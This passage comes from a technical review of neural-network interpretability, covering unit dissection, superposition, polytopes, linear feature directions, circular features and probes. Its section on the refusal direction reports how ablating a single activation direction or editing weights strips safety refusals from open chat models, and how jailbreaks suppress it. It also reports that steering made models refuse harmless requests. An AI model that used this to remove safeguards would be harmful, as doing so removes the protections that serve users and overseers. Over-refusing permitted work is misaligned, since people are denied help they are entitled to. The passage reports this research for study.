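They then took a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and rotated its activation space at random, making each new axis a mixture of all 256 units. The new axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, and smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer's weights can undo it exactly. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retraining the later layers gave 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

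The two results can both hold because they measure different things. Suppose a direction gives equal weight to a dog unit and a car unit, and the dog unit sometimes reaches much higher values than the car unit. The top ten images may then all show dogs. At a lower cut-off, the direction also picks out cars. If it marks 1,000 positions, half of them dogs and half cars, and the dataset contains 1,000 dog positions, its IoU for "dog" is 500/1,500, or 0.33. A unit that marked exactly the dog positions would score 1, although its top ten images might look no better.

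In one such case from the extended study, the top images for a mixture of units consistently showed heads, but the mixture's IoU for "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. The vocabulary also matters, because the IoU test covers only labelled concepts, while a person looking at ten images can accept any common property, even one without a name.

Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that units are no better than random directions therefore does not hold for this network, although their observation about top images still stands. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treated units' advantage over random directions as established and examined whether those units matter for accuracy. But the advantage depends on how the network is trained. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation,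 which rescales each unit's outputs. They suspected that this rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

Showing that a network uses a unit requires an intervention, not just a high IoU. Bau and several of the same researchers carried out such interventions in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). According to *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), setting a single "snow" unit to zero reduced a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Some single units therefore affect the output as their labels suggest, though the classifier could still recognise most ski resorts without its snow unit.

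### Describing units with formulas

A single label can be too simple to describe a unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for logical formulas, such as "(water or river) and not blue". Because a formula marks a region of each image just as a concept does, they could score it with the same IoU. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so their search kept the ten best, extended each with another concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, kept the ten best of the results, and repeated this up to a maximum length.

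They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For a unit with the single label "bullring", the longer formula listed many kinds of sports field but excluded football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

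These scores are low for a logical description. If a unit's region and a formula's region have the same area, an IoU of 0.099 means that only 18% of each lies inside the other. A low score is also easy to raise by adding another concept with OR. At an IoU of 0.05, the added concept raises the score if more than one in 21 of the pixels it adds fall inside the unit's region. One in 21 is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but it is weak evidence that the unit responds to the concept.

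Some of the ORs reflect gaps in the dataset's labels more than the unit's behaviour. For example, the formula for one unit was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but Mu and Andreas recognised the unit as a detector of vertical rails, which had no label in the dataset. With that label, the formula would have needed only one concept. A formula with several alternatives therefore doesn't show that a unit has several conditions for firing.

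The formulas also describe which images activate a unit, not how its weights combine its inputs. They resemble the pedagogical methods of rule extraction, applied to one unit at a time. The formulas still led to some successful predictions. One unit that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and the answers of several other networks changed too. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied. They warned against treating the formulas as proof of what causes a decision.

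A formula can fit a unit well even if the unit isn't doing something sensible. In the same study, a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another tended to be less accurate when the units with the best-fitting formulas were active. Many of those units relied on crude cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the method by fitting formulas to several ranges of a unit's output, including values below the top 0.5%. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced the first practical search that is certain to find the best-scoring formula, given a maximum length and some limits on how concepts combine. In the hardest setting, with many overlapping concepts, the older search had missed the best formula for 9%, 23%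 and 39% of units in three networks. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.077 rather than 0.073 for the affected units in the first network.

The logic sometimes changed more than the score. For one unit, "(table or sink) and white" became "(white and table) or sink", so a sink no longer had to be white. For another, two formulas had exactly the same score:

- (ball pit or flower) and not dining room
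- (flower and not dining room) or ball pit

The two formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no such image. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because the first suggests an untested exception. But the second implies that the unit would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which is also untested.

### Reading logic from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between units in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. They proposed that the network's basic elements are features, which correspond to directions in activation space and often to single units, and that weights connect these features into circuits. They reported circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features, so they interpreted features as directions and some connections as logic.

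Their car detector receives input from window and wheel detectors in the previous layer. Its weights favour windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. Positive weights alone don't show that the unit requires both windows above and wheels below. As with the AND unit, that depends on the threshold and the range of the inputs.

A more complicated circuit detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later unit responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases", which is an OR, and noted that the inhibition makes it partly like XOR.

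A simplified version shows how much depends on the strength of the inhibition. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing each way, let c be the strength of the inhibition, and let the later unit add the two results:

output = ReLU(L − cR) + ReLU(R − cL).

If only one kind of head is present, with a strength of 1, the output is 1. If both are present, the output is 2(1 − c) for any c up to 1. When c is 1, the output is 0, so the circuit computes XOR. When c is 0.5, the output is 1, so the same circuit computes OR. The real circuit also has more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways.

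The best test of such a reading is to change the weights and see whether the output changes as predicted. For an earlier circuit that detects curves, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to their explanation and largely reproduced the original units' behaviour. They had not yet edited the dog-head circuit.

### Units with several unrelated meanings

Some units did not fit any such reading. One unit in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated it, and these contained whiskers and shiny car fronts as separate things rather than a property that cats and cars share. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported a unit activated most strongly by an image that mixed a dog and a bathtub.

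Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If two units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

The car detector suggested one reason why such units exist. In the next layer, its signal spread over several units that mainly detected dogs, instead of going to another dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, they can be distinguished in a later layer by the overall pattern of activity.

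### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea in networks small enough to understand fully. Each input is a list of n numbers, which stand for features. Each feature is absent (0) with a fixed probability, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover it:

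h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, Wᵀh gives the dot product of h with each of those directions, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When all of them were usually present, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

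The simplest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why rarity matters. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average value for the second. Or the features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and be recovered as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). With sharing, both estimates are exact when at most one feature is present. If both are present, each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values. If the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3 with sharing and p/3 − p²/4 without it.

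| Probability that each feature is present | Error when sharing | Error when storing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues varied how rare and how important the second feature was, and found that trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring it, letting it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

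In the pentagon, the five directions are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the measurements along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The correct feature keeps a value of 0.69, which slightly longer vectors can restore to 1. The thresholds therefore let the network store more directions than dimensions.

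The weights of a single hidden coordinate do not correspond to a rule here. Rotating the pentagon changes all of these weights but none of the outputs, because the outputs depend only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them.

Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes the units' own axes special, which may also explain why rotation removed so many of Bau and colleagues' detectors. With ten features and five hidden units, when features were common, the best networks represented the most important features with single units and did not represent the least important. When features were a little rarer, three units represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of units, and since five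 units form ten pairs, each feature could have its own pair.

In an on-or-off version of this last code, unit 1 belongs to four pairs, so it fires if at least one of four unrelated features is present. This rule correctly describes when unit 1 fires, but no later unit needs to use it. A later unit that detects the feature stored by units 1 and 2 must compute the AND of the two, so what unit 1's firing indicates depends on which other units are firing. The code works only because the stored features rarely occur together. If the features stored by pairs 1–3 and 2–4 are both present, units 1 to 4 all fire, and the code wrongly indicates four more features, including the one stored by pair 1–2.

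This model is a limited guide to real networks. Its task doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and training avoids the ReLU's effect where possible, for instance by setting biases that keep the units above zero. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model to compute absolute values, for which the ReLU is useful, and found that it could compute in superposition too. They thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

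*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that superposition is a widely accepted explanation of polysemantic units, but it is not the only one. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units formed even though the network had enough units to give each feature its own. Noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can cause this, so a polysemantic unit does not prove that a layer has too few units for its features. Researchers working on a method called PURE separated the different circuits that pass through a unit and obtained purer concepts without changing the network.

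### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, objected that directions leave out part of what a ReLU network does. Each unit switches on or off at a boundary in the space of inputs, and together these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope no unit switches, so the network multiplies every input by the same weights and adds the same constant. Crossing a boundary changes the weights and the constant.

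A spline code identifies each polytope by listing which units are on and which are off. In the small XOR network built from OR and NAND, for example, the strip of accepted inputs has the code (1, 1). The code is a logical description, while the behaviour inside each polytope is purely directional. The drawback is that the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of units.

To show that direction alone does not determine meaning, Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor, which changes the activation vector's length but not its direction. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's classification changed to "cheetah". It should have stayed the same if direction determined meaning and length determined only the strength of that meaning.

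The AND unit shows how scaling activations can switch a unit on without changing their direction. With a threshold of 1.5, it is off for (0.6, 0.6), which sums to 1.2, and on for (1.2, 1.2), which sums to 2.4. If every threshold in a ReLU network were zero, scaling up the activations would never switch a unit on or off. The effect comes from the thresholds, which also distinguished AND from OR when the two gates had the same weights.

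One reply was that the result is unsurprising, because activations much larger than any seen in training are outside the range the later layers have learned to handle. Black and colleagues agreed, but objected that the directional account doesn't specify this range. They predicted that polytope boundaries would. If so, the network's answers should change mostly where the boundaries are dense.

The evidence supported this only in part. Scaling an activation down revealed dense boundaries about halfway to the origin, while scaling it up often changed the answer in regions with few boundaries. The evidence better supported another prediction, that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference appeared only in the trained network, and it was small but grew in later layers.

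Black and colleagues also grouped together inputs with similar activations or similar spline codes, and most of the groups had a single clear meaning. Critics pointed out that almost any account would predict this, since a network that treats similar inputs alike will give them similar activations. A more telling test would be to show that the different meanings of one polysemantic direction occupy separate regions along it. The results also gave some support to reading units as directions. The directions that accounted for most of the activity in a layer, which the team found with a standard method, mostly had a single meaning in both InceptionV1 and a small language model.

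Others replied that the directional account never assumed the whole network is linear. It holds that directions are meaningful at each layer, and that the nonlinear steps between layers turn one set of meaningful directions into another. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so the polytope description is always true but may not be informative. Black and colleagues accepted that they had no way to break this description into features that a person could understand separately. They also acknowledged that the directional account had been good enough for Cammarata and colleagues to rebuild some circuits by hand in 2021.

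Another reply was that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, should tend to learn to store features as directions. A transformer rescales its activation vector to a roughly standard length before each processing step, which removes much of the information that length could carry. The polytope researchers thought this argument reasonable but untested, and added that the steps after the rescaling are still nonlinear.

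## Evidence for and against feature directions in language models, 2022–2026

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, each token has an activation vector, often with thousands of coordinates. Every layer computes new vectors from these and adds them to the existing ones. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the layers pass information along by adding vectors, features could plausibly be directions in this space.

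This claim became widely known as the linear representation hypothesis after Elhage and colleagues stated it in their 2022 work on superposition. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and finds that the phrase has several meanings across these papers.

The strong form is that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The weak form is that some features do. It is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those features.

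In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a causal form of the claim that features are directions, for concepts with paired opposites such as male and female. It requires that the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept in the output. They proved that these conditions fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles, but their proof covers only the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

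The survey proposes that every claim name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. Results can depend on the dataset. For example, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Results can also depend on the feature. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

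A claim about a feature should also specify whether the network uses it. Under the survey's definition, a feature is linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts it to within a stated error. Meeting this definition shows only that an observer can decode the feature. The network uses the representation if changing the representation alters the output as a real change in the feature would.

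### Finding and testing a direction

A linear probe is in effect an extra threshold unit that researchers attach to a network. They record activations for inputs with and without some property, then fit weights and a threshold that separate the two groups. They have to test the probe on new inputs because, as Cover's theorem implies, a hyperplane in thousands of dimensions can split a few thousand points in almost any way.

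A simpler method is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference of means.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vectors it receives. It is trained to reproduce each vector while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit, or latent, turns on when its input passes a threshold, and then adds its own direction to the reconstruction. A latent therefore combines a gate with a direction, and researchers still have to work out what it responds to.

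Two interventions test whether a network uses a direction r, taken here to have length 1. Steering adds a multiple of r to the activation x, and ablation removes whatever part of x lies along r:

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x·r)r

The best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with features for cats and happiness. Suppose a text about a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) responds to both, but one with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for cat texts, happy or not, and 0 for happy texts without cats. Steering along (1, −1) to add "cat" will also subtract "happy", because (1, −1) is two steps of "cat" minus one step of "happy".

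### The refusal direction

Chat models are safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) followed the same steps to look for a direction behind this behaviour in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the reply.
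2. They computed a difference of means for every layer and token position, which gave a list of candidate directions.
3. They tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best prevented refusal when ablated and caused it when added, with little other change.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

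Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no layer writes along the direction. They tried the edit on 159 harmful requests from a standard test, with and without each model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For three Qwen models, the edit succeeded 78–84% of the time with the system prompt and 75–79% without it. For three Llama 2 models, it succeeded 4–23% of the time with the system prompt and 61–80% without it. The effect of the same edit can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text, which is a good reason to name the dataset.

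The edit had little effect on most other abilities. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently across models, including a drop from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

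These interventions are strong evidence that the models use the direction, but they don't establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or might not stand for anything with a simple name. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) suppress the refusal direction while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

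### Several directions for one behaviour

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them without changing replies to harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone is the set of all combinations, with non-negative coefficients, of a few perpendicular directions. Nearly any direction in a cone controls refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

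Even a single threshold unit can have a cone of directions, so a cone doesn't by itself show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and the model refuses when an AND unit with weights (1, 1) and threshold 1.5 fires. The directions with no negative coordinate form a cone. Adding enough of any of them makes the unit fire on a harmless request, and ablating any of them from (1, 1) stops it firing by leaving a sum of at most 1.

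Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also tested whether the directions were independent. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions in early layers changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so being perpendicular did not make them independent. They then searched for directions whose ablation leaves the others' strength nearly unchanged at every layer, and found several that still controlled refusal. In one small model, ablating four or more of these together prevented refusal more often than ablating the difference of means. These directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

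Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6 (an angle of about 53–66 degrees), and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

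Steering along any of these directions had almost the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification. The directions differed more under ablation. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

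The threshold unit helps to explain why steering and ablation gave different results. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR, so pushing either input high enough makes it fire, but ablating one input has no effect while the other is on. Steering can therefore make distinct causes look like one, and separating them requires removing them one at a time and in combination. A single direction describes well how to switch off safety refusals, but it doesn't describe everything that leads a model to refuse.

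### Days and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its space can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to two values.

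"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

To find out whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circles can be decoded from GPT-2 too, but it doesn't use them successfully for this task, since it answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many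 as guessing would.

Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in a looser sense, since it lies in a plane. A single threshold unit can also pick out any one day. Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are about 51 degrees apart, so when the days are projected onto Monday's direction, Monday is at 1, its neighbours are at 0.62 and the other days are below 0. A unit with that direction as its weight vector and a threshold of 0.8 fires only for Monday. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the view that each feature is a separate line, but hyperplanes can still be used to read the days.

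In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers in a similar but more complicated shape, a generalised helix, which combines a line with several circles of different periods. The models add two numbers by combining their angles, as on a clock. On a circle with period 10, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, so this circle gives the last digit of 12.

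Models may use these number circles even for calculations with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10, then converting 14 to February. The model reuses 28 units in one layer across different tasks of this kind, and groups of these units compute the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. This is compatible with the earlier interventions if the model uses the circle of months to identify the month in the question and other features to do the addition. An intervention that changes an answer can show that a representation supplies information without showing that its shape performs the calculation.

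### What lies between two days

If the circle of days represents a continuous quantity, points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found hints that they do. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. Moving the activation around the circle at an early layer changed the output little near each day and quickly between days, like a series of switches. Doing the same at a layer near the output gave smoother changes, which explains why earlier work had seen a continuous response.

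Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. So the model has a usable direction for time of day, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

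When a prompt supported two days equally, the activation usually stayed aligned with one of them and moved closer to the centre, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. The best description therefore combines seven discrete states with a graded position along each spoke. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, so concepts such as colour may behave differently. They also caution that the names of the days in the output vocabulary account for part of the switching.

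### Circles made from one-dimensional features

A circle can also appear when every feature has its own direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words present in passages of Wikipedia text. In the main example, the network compressed 10,000 possible words into 1,000 dimensions. Each word had one direction by design, yet the directions for the 12 months formed a circle.

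The months formed a circle because of how often they appear together in the text, where January appears with December and February more often than with August. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, overlap between directions was mostly noise for the ReLU to remove. Here the overlap was often helpful, since the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". A purely linear decoder could still recover the individual months, explaining 98% of their variance. When the network had more dimensions, the directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

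Prieto and colleagues distinguish this case from networks that need coordinates for a calculation. They trained one network on modular addition, which wraps round like a clock, and another to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities. The inputs had no correlations that could explain a pattern, but the first network still developed circles and the second developed a map. Accuracy stayed at 93–94% when only the relevant coordinates were kept, and fell to 3% for addition and 22% for cities when only they were removed.

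A plot of a circle doesn't show whether the features are the points on the circle or the two coordinates. Experiments with small networks provide a clear example of each, but they don't determine which explanation applies to how a large language model represents the months.

### Codes based on magnitude

The clearest counterexample to the strong form comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to memorise and repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction, in layers like those of an onion.

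A simplified version with a single number shows why no direction can separate such layers. Let s and t each be −1 or +1, and store both as s + 0.1t. The possible values, in order, are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A threshold at 0 recovers s, but t alternates between −1 and +1 along the line, so one threshold cannot recover it. A network has to identify s first, subtract it, and then read t from what is left.

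Networks with 128 or more hidden units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their behaviour was also compatible with the onion code. The onion code result refutes the claim that all networks must represent every feature as a direction. It is weak evidence about transformers, which have a different design and far more dimensions.

### Probes that recover XOR

A probe can also find a direction for something that doesn't seem to be a feature. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that if a language model linearly represents two features a and b, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when the XOR has no apparent use. Marks (2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*) thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion.

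The result was surprising because two feature directions alone don't make XOR decodable. If a adds one vector to the activation and b adds another, a linear probe can't compute their XOR, for the same reason that a single threshold unit can't. The activation must also have a component that depends on a and b together.

That coordinate can be very small. Suppose a adds (1, 0, 0), b adds (0, 1, 0), and the two together add an extra (0, 0, 0.1). A probe with weights (1, 1, −20) then computes a + b − 2ab, which is XOR. The large weight also amplifies any noise in the third coordinate by a factor of 20, so the probe works only if that noise is fairly small.

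One explanation for the extra coordinate is interference. A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that the same units help compute many features. If *b* has already brought a unit close to its limit, adding *a* changes the unit's output less than it otherwise would, so the output carries some information about the combination of *a* and *b*.

The other kind of explanation is that models compute XORs because some are useful. The difficulty is that N features have 2ᴺ − N − 1 XORs of two or more features, or about 10³⁰ for N = 100. Marks notes that this objection is weaker if the XORs are by-products of other computations and use no capacity of their own.

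Accidental XORs could make probes unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect feature *a* using only texts in which feature *b* is absent. In those texts, *a* and "*a* XOR *b*" are always equal, so the probe may learn a mixture of their directions. When *b* is present, "*a* XOR *b*" is the opposite of *a*, so the XOR part of the mixture pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

How much this matters depends on the lengths of the two directions. If they are perpendicular, with length p for a and q for the XOR, the difference of means from the training texts is their sum. The gap along that sum between texts with and without a is p² + q² when b is absent, but p² − q² when b is present. If p is 3 and q is 1, the gap shrinks only from 10 to 8. If p and q are equal, the gap falls to zero and the probe fails completely on the new texts. Marks suggests that probes usually generalise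 because basic features vary more strongly than their XORs, but says it isn't obvious why they should.

High accuracy on new inputs doesn't prove that a direction is one of a network's basic features. A researcher can reduce the risk of misidentifying a feature by varying unrelated properties in the training texts. If all four combinations of the target property and an unrelated one are equally common, the XOR of the two cancels out of the difference of means.

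### Unreliable steering

Steering can work on average and still fail in many individual cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun took pairs of prompts that differed in whether the answer matched the behaviour, averaged the differences between their activations, and added this average to the activations for new questions. Steering worked well for some behaviours but not for others, and on some questions it made the intended answer less likely.

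Two properties of the training activations predicted success. The first was whether the individual differences pointed the same way. If half are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), for example, their average is (1, 0), about 72 degrees from both. The second was how well the matching and non-matching activations separated along the average direction.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting directions for the same behaviour differed noticeably but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one direction tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from how the model represents the behaviour than from how the prompts are worded.

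Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to capture many behaviours. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would also arise if a dataset's label covered several features, each with its own direction. Joad and colleagues' refusal categories show how easily this can happen.

### How many features directions can hold

Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. The number depends on how later layers read the features. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a known result from compressed sensing. If each feature needs a linear probe that recovers its value to within a fixed error ε, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and the researchers proved that the number can't be much smaller.

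The k² comes from interference. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of around 1/√d. A probe for one feature picks up an error of this size from each of the k active features, or up to k/√d in total if all the errors have the same sign. Keeping the total below ε requires d to be at least k²/ε², and the factor of log m allows for pairs of vectors that overlap more than usual.

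For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear reading needs, while the best nonlinear methods need only about twice as many. Garg and colleagues show that almost the same lower limit applies to linear reading even if each probe only has to detect whether its feature is present by applying a threshold, as a gate would.

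These guarantees cover the worst case. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √(k/d). A network that tolerates occasional mistakes can therefore work with far fewer dimensions.

The same calculation makes it less likely that models deliberately store XORs for every pair of features. With 1,000 features and 10 active, 9,900 of the pairwise XORs are true at once, so they lack the sparsity that superposition relies on. Storing the ANDs instead would take fewer dimensions, because only 45 of them are true and a probe can compute XOR from a, b and their AND. But this would still raise the number of active features from 10 to 55, so by the k² rule, reading them all with the same guaranteed accuracy would take about 30 times as many dimensions. Probes may be detecting only a faint, accidental trace of each combination, which wouldn't require these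 extra dimensions.

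## Trained networks read both as rules and as geometry, 2023–2026

Researchers have applied both readings to three kinds of trained network: networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and language models that do arithmetic. The first two tasks have exact rules, so researchers can check whether a unit follows one.

### Cosets and circles

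Modular addition with a modulus of 6 uses only the numbers from 0 to 5, so 4 + 5 gives 3, the remainder after dividing 9 by 6. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) divide these six numbers into sets called cosets: {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The coset of a sum depends only on the cosets of the two numbers added. For example, adding a number from {1, 4} to a number from {2, 5} always gives a number from {0, 3}.

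The even numbers and the odd numbers are also cosets and have the same property. For 4 + 5, the three-way division implies that the answer is 0 or 3, and the even-odd division implies that it is odd. Only 3 meets both conditions.

Placing the numbers on circles gives the same result. Each number x sits at an angle of 60 × f × x degrees, where f is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 2, the numbers 0 and 3 share a point, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. At frequency 3, the even numbers share one point and the odd numbers share the opposite one. At each frequency, a possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the right answer, and its total score is the sum over the two frequencies.

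| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 or 5 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
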